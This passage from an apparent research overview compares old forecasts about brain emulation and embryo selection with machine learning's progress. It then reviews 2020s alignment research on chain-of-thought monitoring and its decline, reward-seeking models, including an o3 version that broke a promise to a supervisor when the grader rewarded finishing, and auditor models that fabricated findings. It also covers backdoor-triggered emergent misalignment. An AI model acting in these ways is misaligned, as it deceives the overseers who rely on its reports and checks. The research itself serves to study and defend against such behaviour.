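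Some of the harshest criticism of these companies has come from their competitors. Herasight accused Nucleus of inflating the accuracy of its predictions. For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the best published score uses 2.3 million variants and explains about 1% of the variance. Nucleus implied that its score, which Herasight says used 12 variants, explained 3–6%. Nucleus replied that it checked its models internally and would publish the results. Parents can't easily judge such disputes, and they must choose an embryo years before they can see how the child turns out.

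The number of children is still tiny. In May 2026 the NPR article *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*, published by Michigan Public, reported that the companies had scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and had helped produce dozens of babies, possibly hundreds. Many of those parents were mainly trying to avoid disease. Even Bostrom's most modest scenario, in which 0.25% of parents select embryos for intelligence, would mean about 9,000 babies a year in the United States alone.

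Medical bodies mostly oppose the practice. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics considers the science too weak to give reliable estimates for embryos. Susan Klugman, its former president, told NPR that the scores were "not yet ready for prime time", especially for complicated traits like IQ. European geneticists and specialists in psychiatric genetics have raised similar objections. The companies reply that they have carefully validated their scores, and that people once condemned IVF too.

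Martschenko and Trejo write in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* that Britain, Germany and France have banned polygenic embryo selection, though loopholes remain. Some British couples have used a loophole to rank their embryos by predicted IQ. The United States has no specific rules, and Martschenko and Trejo say this is why the leading companies are there. They want the US government to regulate the companies before the scores improve further, partly because only wealthy families can afford the service.

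### Stem-cell eggs and sperm, and embryo editing

Larger gains would require either many more embryos or a way to change the ones a couple has. Making eggs and sperm from stem cells would provide more embryos and also make iterated embryo selection possible. Progress has been slow. In 2024 a team at Kyoto University grew human stem cells into early precursors of eggs and sperm. The cells erased most of the chemical marks that control which genes are active, as they must in a real embryo, and multiplied in huge numbers. But they stopped before meiosis, the division in which a cell halves its chromosomes to become an egg or a sperm.

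In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University made eggs in a different way. It removed the nuclei from donated eggs, replaced them with nuclei from skin cells, and then made each egg discard half of its chromosomes. This produced 82 eggs. After fertilisation, about 9% of them developed for six days, but they had abnormal chromosomes. Even if perfected, this method would use up one donated egg for every new one. It could help women who have no eggs of their own, but it would not supply the almost unlimited numbers that Shulman and Bostrom had in mind.

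The NPR article still described lab-grown eggs and sperm, embryo editing and artificial wombs as technologies that some futurists hope to combine with embryo screening. Parents can buy one round of selection, but the repeated rounds that Shulman and Bostrom expected to add over 100 IQ points therefore remain hypothetical.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. In 2025 a start-up called Preventive, backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong, began research on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease.

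Intelligence is a much harder target than a disease that depends on one gene. As an illustration, assume that common variants account for 35% of the variance in IQ, and that this comes from 10,000 variants with equal effects, each present in half of all chromosomes. Each favourable copy then adds

√(2 × 0.35 × 225 / 10,000) ≈ 0.125 IQ points

Replacing both copies of an unfavourable variant would add a quarter of a point, so it would take nearly 30 such edits in one embryo to match the 7 points from choosing among ten embryos. Real variants differ in the size of their effects, so an editor could start with the largest, but would also have to know which variants cause the difference. Embryo selection doesn't require that knowledge, because a variant with no effect of its own predicts almost as well if it is usually inherited with the causal one, though editing it would do nothing.

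## How the forecasts scored and why machine learning went faster

Few of the forecasts from 2008 to 2014 have reached their dates. The table compares the main ones with the position in December 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markram: detailed working model of a human brain | 2009 | Within ten years | Wrong |
| Sandberg, at a conference: human emulation | 2009 | About 20 years away | Almost certain to be wrong |
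| Sandberg and Bostrom: $1 million buys 10^18 operations a second | 2008 | 2019 on the fast trend, 2042 on the slow one | Fast trend wrong, slow trend about right |
| Sandberg's model: human emulation | 2014 | 2.4% before 2040, 50% before 2064 | Not due |
| Hinxton Group: usable human eggs and sperm from stem cells | 2008 | Within ten years | Wrong |
| Hayashi: the same | 2013 | 10 to 50 years | Still open |
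| Bostrom: enough genetic data for reasonably effective embryo selection | 2014 | 2019 to 2024 | About right |
| Bostrom: genetic enhancement affects society | 2014 | Not much before 2050 | Not due |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey: machines can do most professions | 2012–13 | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040 | Not reached, not due |

Careful forecasters, as well as promoters, made poor forecasts for emulation and genetics. Markram had a project to promote, since he ran a brain simulation effort of his own. But the Hinxton Group had nothing obvious to sell and was wrong too. Sandberg was among the most careful people in the field, and his forecast of 20 years from 2009 will almost certainly prove too short.

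Sandberg's 2014 model has held up best, though it has barely been tested. It put the chance of emulation before 2040 at 2.4%, or 10% in the versions that used older computing data, so the absence of emulations in 2026 is no surprise. But almost any forecast would have predicted that. If one person had given emulation a 1% chance by 2026 and another had given it 20%, its absence would favour the first forecast by only 0.99 to 0.80, or about 5 to 4.

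The hardware trends are easier to check. In 2022 Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, became the first officially ranked machine to exceed 10^18 operations a second. The 2008 roadmap's slower trend implied that $600 million would buy that speed in about 2024, and its faster trend implied about 2009. AI chips have improved more quickly than this, but much of their speed comes from circuits for multiplying large matrices, which brain simulations can hardly use.

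The early forecasters were less accurate about what would hold emulation back. Sandberg and Bostrom named computing power and money for scanning, and in most of the scenarios in Sandberg's model, hardware was the last requirement to be met. By 2026, the lack of measurements from living brains was a more serious problem. Schons's current range for a human emulation, from the late 2040s to the end of the century, still includes the 2014 median of 2064.

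Bostrom's timetable for embryo selection has been more accurate. Companies began selling predictions of intelligence in 2025, a year after the period he allowed for collecting the data ended. Few parents have bought them so far, but he allowed another ten years for that.

### Whether people expected machine intelligence too late

The 2012–13 survey has not clearly failed either. A straight line between its medians of 10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040 gives about 28% by 2030. If machines could do most professions by 2030, the typical respondent's forecast would have been somewhat late but not badly wrong.

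Researchers in later surveys gave later dates, partly because the question became harder. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey whose question covered almost all economically relevant tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues returned to the stricter definition when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

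| Survey year | What machines must do | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2019, the year before GPT-3 appeared, people who had also answered in 2016 moved their forecast later, from 2062 to 2076.

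None of these dates is firm, because the answers varied with how the question was asked. In 2023, researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues asked another group about automating every occupation instead of every task, and that group's 50% date was 2116, although the two questions seem to describe nearly the same thing.

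Events since 2017 have favoured the earlier dates given by the AGI group in the 2012–13 survey over those of the most cited researchers. Critics had reasonably suspected that the survey's forecasts were too early. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) pointed out that the survey's largest group came from the AGI field, whose members might be predisposed to expect early success.

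Single milestones are easier to score than general dates. In 2023 researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 in a similar survey in December 2024. AI solved its first Millennium problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after that survey and about 28 years before the median date. It solved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

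They also misjudged the order in which machines would master tasks. In 2023 they predicted that machines were 17 years from wiring a new house and 22 years from proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals.

Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. The table gives some of the results. FrontierMath tests hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The 80% time horizon is stricter than METR's usual measure because it requires a model to succeed four times in five.

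| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

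On the first two measures, Todd had been more optimistic than most. He attributes his mistakes partly to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last. He also misjudged how test scores grow. When scores grow by multiplication, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had tended to expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months usually happened within six to 18. Ignoring people with something to sell would have been right for Markram's brain simulation forecast in 2009 but wrong for the AI company leaders' forecasts in 2025. One likely reason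 is that the company leaders had seen unreleased models and could extrapolate from scaling laws, whereas Markram had no comparable trend to rely on.

Most of the measures Todd scored are marked automatically, and AI has improved fastest on tasks like that, so forecasters may have been less wrong about other kinds of work. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue from leading AI models by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

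Some forecasters have since moved their dates much closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, the most bullish of the forecasters gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. Their new dates draw on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

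Forecasts that put machine intelligence too late were therefore further off than any of the careful forecasts for emulation or embryo selection. But the respondents surveyed in 2012–13 were less wrong than the researchers surveyed between 2016 and 2024, even though the later group had more evidence.

### What made the difference

People have offered at least seven explanations besides money for machine learning's lead. The next table compares how fully each route met the condition behind each explanation. It lists polygenic scores and cognitive drugs separately because only the scores improved greatly.

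| Condition | Machine learning | Brain emulation | Polygenic scores | Cognitive drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short experiments | Hours to weeks | Weeks to years | Days for a score, 20 years for a child | Hours to days |
| Cheap measure of progress | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Useful products along the way | Yes | Few | A few, since 2021 | Yes |
| Data that already existed | Yes | No | Partly | Little |
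| Equipment that other markets paid for | Yes | Computers, but not microscopes | Yes | Little needed |
| Progress without understanding the brain | Yes | Partly | Yes | Only by luck |
| Few limits on human subjects | Yes | For animals only | For data, not embryos | Mostly |

Cognitive drugs have barely changed, even though their trials are short and use standard tests, and millions of people already want them. Those conditions help researchers search quickly for improvements, but they don't guarantee that there are any to find. In machine learning, more data and computing power reliably produced better models. Nobody has an equivalent for drugs, because a larger dose of Ritalin mostly brings larger side effects.

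Short experiments still helped machine learning a great deal. A team that trains one model a week can run about 50 experiments a year, each building on the last, while a team that has to grow neurons in a dish for a month can run 12. Embryo selection is even slower, because a child from an embryo selected in 2025 will not reach adulthood until the 2040s.

But geneticists avoided most of that wait by testing their scores on people who were already adults. Fruit flies mature in about ten days, yet no one has faithfully emulated one. The largest AI models now take months to train, though developers can try their ideas on small ones first. The length of an experiment better explains why enhanced people will arrive late than why brain models are still poor.

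A quick, easy measure of progress seems more important. A language model's developers can test any change on text the model has not seen and get a score the same day. Brain emulation has no comparable measure. Zanichelli and colleagues define a minimal brain emulation by what it must include: nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, a variety of cell types, and activity on the timescale of single spikes. A model could meet all these requirements and still behave wrongly, and a model with the wrong settings can still match recordings.

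AI researchers had easy-to-run tests well before 2012, such as sets of handwritten digits, so a good measure was not enough. Still, brain emulation and biological enhancement advanced most where researchers had one. Geneticists can calculate how much of the variance in a trait a genetic score predicts, and the best reported figure for cognitive ability rose from 2.5% to 16.4% in about 12 years. Researchers who map brains can measure tracing errors and the cost per neuron, and both have fallen sharply. Nobody has a similar measure for whether the synapses in a brain model change as real ones do, and that work has moved slowly.

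The same pattern holds for existing data. AI developers could draw on the photographs and text already on the internet. Geneticists could study over a million people partly because many health studies had already recorded participants' years of schooling. Almost nobody had recorded whole brains for other purposes, so emulation researchers had to make nearly every measurement themselves. When the fruit fly's wiring became available, two teams published useful models of it within the year.

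The internet, however, held a huge amount of text by 2000, twenty years before GPT-3, so data cannot explain the timing. Developers also needed computers that could use the text, and video games had helped to pay for those. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. They thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI most, and that halving researchers' effort or the progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. But the differences were modest, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

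Cheap computing helps to explain why machine learning took off in the 2010s, but not why emulation didn't, because emulation researchers could buy the same processors. The difference was whether the equipment each route lacked had a large market. Machine learning needed faster graphics processors, which gamers also wanted, and biological enhancement needed cheaper DNA sequencing, which was also in demand for medicine. Emulation needed microscopes that could image a whole brain, and those had no large market.

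Products sold along the way also matter, but mainly when selling them helps improve the next version. An image classifier that makes mistakes can still sort photographs, and a language model can earn money long before it can do a whole job. Developers then spend the revenue on more computing power for a better model. Only research funders would pay for a partial emulation of a human brain. Ritalin has sold for decades, but nobody has learned from those sales how to make a stronger drug. Products came too late to explain how machine learning's lead began, because the 2012 network and the first GPT models were research projects with no customers.

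### Understanding the brain, and experimenting on people

Machine learning's developers did not need to know how people think. In an excerpt from his book *The God Test*, published in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls the older expectation that programmers would have to explicitly program the link between words and meanings. In a 2018 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the Toronto team, said it worked much better to start with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever". He added that a trained model has plenty of such knowledge, but people did not put it there.

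AI might have taken a very long time if it had required a theory of the brain. Müller and Bostrom report that, of 89 participants surveyed at the 2006 Dartmouth conference, 29% said it would take a century or more to understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate human thought, and 21% said it would never happen.

Hanson had expected emulation to come first because it seemed to need no theory of intelligence. He was right that designing intelligence by hand would be hard. But emulation needs a great many measurements of how neurons and synapses behave, and these have been hard to get. Training a neural network requires neither the theory nor the measurements.

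In genetics, as in AI, the method that needed less understanding advanced first, provided there was enough data. Companies already sell embryo selection, but nobody can yet edit embryos for intelligence, which requires knowing much more about what each genetic variant does.

Ethical and legal limits seem to have mattered less so far. Researchers can't slice the brain of a living volunteer, and some countries ban polygenic embryo selection. But no such rule stopped anyone from emulating a worm, and few parents have selected embryos for intelligence even in the United States, which has no such ban. These limits would matter far more if the technology worked well. After emulating a mouse, researchers would need recordings from human brains, and iterated embryo selection would need trials that produce children.

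### Whether money caused the lead

AI companies now have far more money than brain researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of $100 billion in July 2026 was nearly ten times what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded for neuroscience in 2024. *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025) reports that NIH neuroscience funding rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, or from 17% to 28% of the agency's outside grants. Much of this money goes to disease research and very little to emulation.

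Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. If each cost $200,000 a year, the field's payroll would be $100 million, or a thousandth of the two AI companies' revenue. They point out that in a field this small, one person's arrival or departure can change its direction.

Brain research had more money than machine learning when machine learning took the lead, so a lack of funding doesn't explain why emulation lost. The Toronto team trained its 2012 network on two gaming cards worth a total of roughly $1,000. The next year, the American BRAIN Initiative, a programme to develop tools for studying the brain, started with $100 million, and the European Union launched the roughly €600 million Human Brain Project. Outside estimates put the final training run for GPT-3 in 2020 at a few million dollars, less than the BRAIN Initiative was spending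 every week by 2023.

Large investments in AI mostly followed results. Google bought the Toronto researchers' company in 2013, a few months after they won the contest. Microsoft reportedly committed $10 billion to OpenAI in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. An exception came in 2015, when OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion before the company had produced anything.

After that, money became a cause, because the returns to computing power diminish so steeply that only very rich companies could afford to continue. Money probably explains much of the size of machine learning's lead in 2026, but little of how the lead began.

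More money would also have helped emulation, but much depends on how it is spent. The Human Brain Project had a large budget but lacked the data it needed. Spending on mapping has worked much better. Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost about as much as the BRAIN Initiative received in 2025. With budgets as large as AI's, researchers could probably scan a human brain decades sooner, but they would still have to learn how its synapses change.

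Public funding can also fall for reasons unrelated to results. The BRAIN Initiative's budget dropped from about $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025, even though the fruit fly and mouse maps appeared in those years. In The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025), 33 neuroscientists said they received about 60% of their funding from governments, and many wanted to rely less on government money.

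### Which way ideas flowed

Bostrom and Salamon had worried that emulation research would speed up AI by revealing how brains compute. Neuroscience did give AI some of its founding ideas, including neural networks. In experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in cats' brains that respond to edges in particular places. The convolutional layers in the Toronto network descend from a design based on those experiments.

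Most of those ideas were decades old by 2012, and few of the later advances came from studying the brain. The transformer, scaling laws and improvements to gradient descent came from engineering and mathematics. Respondents to the 2012–13 survey had ranked computational neuroscience ahead of faster hardware and large datasets, but hardware and data turned out to matter more.

Some ideas went from AI to neuroscience. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a method of learning from the difference between one prediction of reward and the next. In 1997 neuroscientists reported that dopamine cells in monkeys' brains seem to signal this kind of difference.

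Emulation research in particular has contributed very little to AI so far. The first connectome of an adult fly's whole brain came out seven years after the transformer, and the leading language models do not use it. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the worry that emulation research would advance AI, because so few people worked on emulation. AI developers might still learn something from detailed recordings of a whole mouse brain, but they would use it to improve systems that already work, rather than as the missing idea Bostrom had in mind.

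AI has helped map brains and build polygenic scores, and so has helped the other routes much more than they have helped AI. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recent methods have cut the error rates of automated proofreading about tenfold. They also used language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to search the literature and draft parts of their report on brain emulation. Neuroscientists told The Transmitter that computational neuroscience was advancing faster than other branches of neuroscience.

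## 2020 to 2026: what aligning machine learning systems depends on

Bostrom warned in 2014 that machine learning might advance without its developers fully understanding their models, and this is what happened. Since about 2020, developers have been trying to make large language models do what people intend. Some features of these models have made that easier than expected, and others have made it harder.

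### Human concepts

In his 2014 book, Bostrom discussed how hard it would be to write a human value into a program. A machine told to make people smile, for example, might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Language models partly avoid this problem because they learn from text that people wrote. A model will predict the next line of a story about a betrayed friend better if it has some representation of betrayal. A developer can then ask in plain English for an honest answer, without first defining honesty in code.

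Researchers can test whether a model contains anything like a concept. In the 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They examined its activations, the numbers a network calculates while it processes a text, and found a pattern that represented Texas. When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They also found overlapping patterns when they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, so the model was doing more than linking particular words.

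The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Texas is a much simpler concept than honesty. A model that understands honesty also won't necessarily be honest, since the same understanding helps it lie convincingly. Developers therefore have to train the model further to influence how it uses what it knows.

### Preference training

The usual method, which OpenAI and others developed before ChatGPT, has three steps:

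1. Show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Repeat this for many requests.
2. Train a second network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer.
3. Use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well.

In the third step, the training maximises

expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates people's judgement and is least reliable on answers unlike those people compared. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange answers that happen to score well.

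When training finds the best possible balance, each answer's new probability is proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a model gives an honest answer 99% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time. The reward model scores the honest answer 1 and mistakenly scores the flattering one 5. With β = 4, flattery rises only to about 3% of answers. With β = 1 it rises to 36%, and with β = 0.5 to 97%. A strong penalty (a high β) limits the damage from wrong scores, but it also limits how much the model can learn from correct ones.

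Preference training made models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

In 2026 OpenAI tested whether rewarding good conduct in some situations would improve it in others. Its researchers wrote training scenarios in areas such as health, law and business, and rewarded traits such as honesty and fairness. They added a small amount of this material to an ordinary reinforcement learning mix and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and computing power. The model trained with the extra material did better on over 80% of more than 50 evaluations, by over 9 percentage points on average.

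OpenAI did not publish the training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to repeat the result with open models and their own data. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, using only 100 training steps, or about 51,000 attempts at problems. The effect was much weaker on two other models. They suspect their data was not good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve. The method seems to work, but outsiders can't yet tell how much it depends on the model and the data.

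### Access to the model's workings

A developer can inspect every parameter and activation of a model. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in the activations and change them to see how the model responds.

In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers tested how much this access helps. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Besides using interpretability, the successful teams searched the training data and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the result is better evidence for the value of access in general than for interpretability alone. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a similar model so that others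 could test their own methods on it.

Developers can also copy a model exactly, change one thing and run the same test thousands of times. Rosu and Wang (2026) used this ability to train one model to investigate others in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote a hidden behaviour into the instructions of each model under investigation, so they knew what the investigator should find.

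Rosu and Wang first rewarded the auditor for concerning findings, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then rewarded it for identifying the planted behaviour, and it learned to state conclusions it had not established. Next, they had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and they included targets with nothing to find. Trained this way, Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. It also did well on models that had learned their hidden behaviour through training, which is closer to the real problem.

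Researchers can run such experiments quickly enough to find a fault in their method and try again, but they still need to know the right answer or have another way to recognise a bad one.

### Readable reasoning and its decline

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This lets a person or another model look for signs of an intention to cheat before the reasoning model acts, although nobody designed it as a safety measure.

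*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how useful monitoring a model's reasoning is with three kinds of test. In the first, the researchers change something in a task that affects the model's behaviour and check whether a monitor can detect the effect from the reasoning. The second tests whether a monitor can tell how the model solved a problem, and the third tests whether it can tell if the result has some property, such as containing a cheat. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was usually more informative. Frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. In 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, released most of the test data.

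A model's written chain of thought need not match the computation that produces its answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading chains of thought might be a fragile way to oversee models, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability.

Early results on monitoring models' written reasoning were encouraging. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling this reasoning when asked to, and became worse at it with further training after the initial text stage. But by November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, had found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. Models that predict text better can also do more without writing out their reasoning.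 Wang and colleagues call the measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical paper, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

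Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example through training to shorten it, and monitoring improved in all three. The method uses no monitor during training, so it does not directly teach a model to fool one. Nobody has shown that it can keep up with the changes in the largest models.

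### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score from the program or model that grades each attempt, which may not be the behavior the developer wanted. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists common examples, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program or playing down problems in a report.

Preference training can go wrong in a similar way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and people often like being agreed with.

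More worryingly, a model might learn a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that pursues the developer's aims whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for it by making the two disagree. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which had included no safety training. For each version they did the following:

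1. Make two identical copies.
2. Train one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers which say that the grader prefers one way of writing code and that users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer another.
3. Train the other copy on documents that say the reverse.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

A model that ignores the grader should not side with it in either case. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a model that read them in its instructions might suspect a test. They also had to make the grader's preference conflict with another party's, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models often inferred that others wanted the same thing.

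Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their responses to conflicts between other parties changed much less. The researchers then tested a more serious conflict, in which the model had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could not finish the task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
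|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under that condition would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy.

To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, each to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, describes two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. One sided with the grader far more than its unmodified counterpart did, with a gap of 86 points compared with 33. The other, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, changed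 much less.

The o3 result comes from only one training run, mostly on coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the original result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, and that the amount or kind of training may matter.

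In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the late and early versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Interpretability offers another way to look for the problem. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's activations found signs of grader awareness even though the model had written nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the pattern that represented the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the pattern was more than a by-product, at least in that model.

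### Why training spreads some traits

A trait can become more common without anyone rewarding it, if it tends to accompany success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection:

change in the trait's share = cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 otherwise, w is the weight training gives the attempt, and cov is the covariance of z and w, which is positive when they tend to rise together.

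Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and thinks about the grader in four of them. Three of those four succeed, but only one of the others does. If training gives successes twice the weight of failures, the average weight is 1.5 and the covariance between an attempt's weight and whether it involves thinking about the grader is 0.125. The share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader then rises by 0.125 / 1.5, or about 8 percentage points, from 50% to 58%, even though the reward depended only on success.

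In the paper's simulation, too, traits spread if they were associated with high reward and declined if they were associated with low reward. A trait that never appeared could not spread, which suggests that developers might do well to remove an unwanted trait before reinforcement learning starts.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more or less common. The framework is meant to find the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause instead of the symptoms.

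Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If 10,000 training steps are split evenly across ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 1,000 steps of practice. With a thousand kinds, it gets about ten. Working out what the grader rewards can help with every task, so it gets all 10,000 steps in both cases. In the toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. This remains a hypothesis for large models, but it matters because developers have good reasons to vary training. Variety also won't expose a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what each grader rewards, since it earns the same reward as an aligned model, and penalising it when it is caught may only improve its guesses.

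### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to a set of ordinary questions were harmful or hostile, and these included claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

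Training on insecure code did not make the model hostile elsewhere when the users in the examples said they needed the code for a security class. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. Someone who secretly gives a trusting person dangerous code is malicious, while someone who supplies it for a lesson is helpful, and a model that has learned from human writing can represent that difference. Training in deceit may therefore spread to new situations through the same concepts that let training in honesty spread.

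In another version, only the training examples that included a particular phrase contained flaws. The model then gave hostile answers only when that phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have missed the problem.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI later examined the internal activity of models affected in this way. They found patterns associated with villainous characters, including one that strongly controlled the hostile behaviour. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. That is encouraging when developers know something has gone wrong, but a model that behaves well on tests may still have hidden triggers.

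Cheating during reinforcement learning can have similar effects. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to exploit their graders also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. Developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that cheating no longer goes against its instructions. This seems to work for the same reason as the security class.

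### Easier than feared, or not yet tested

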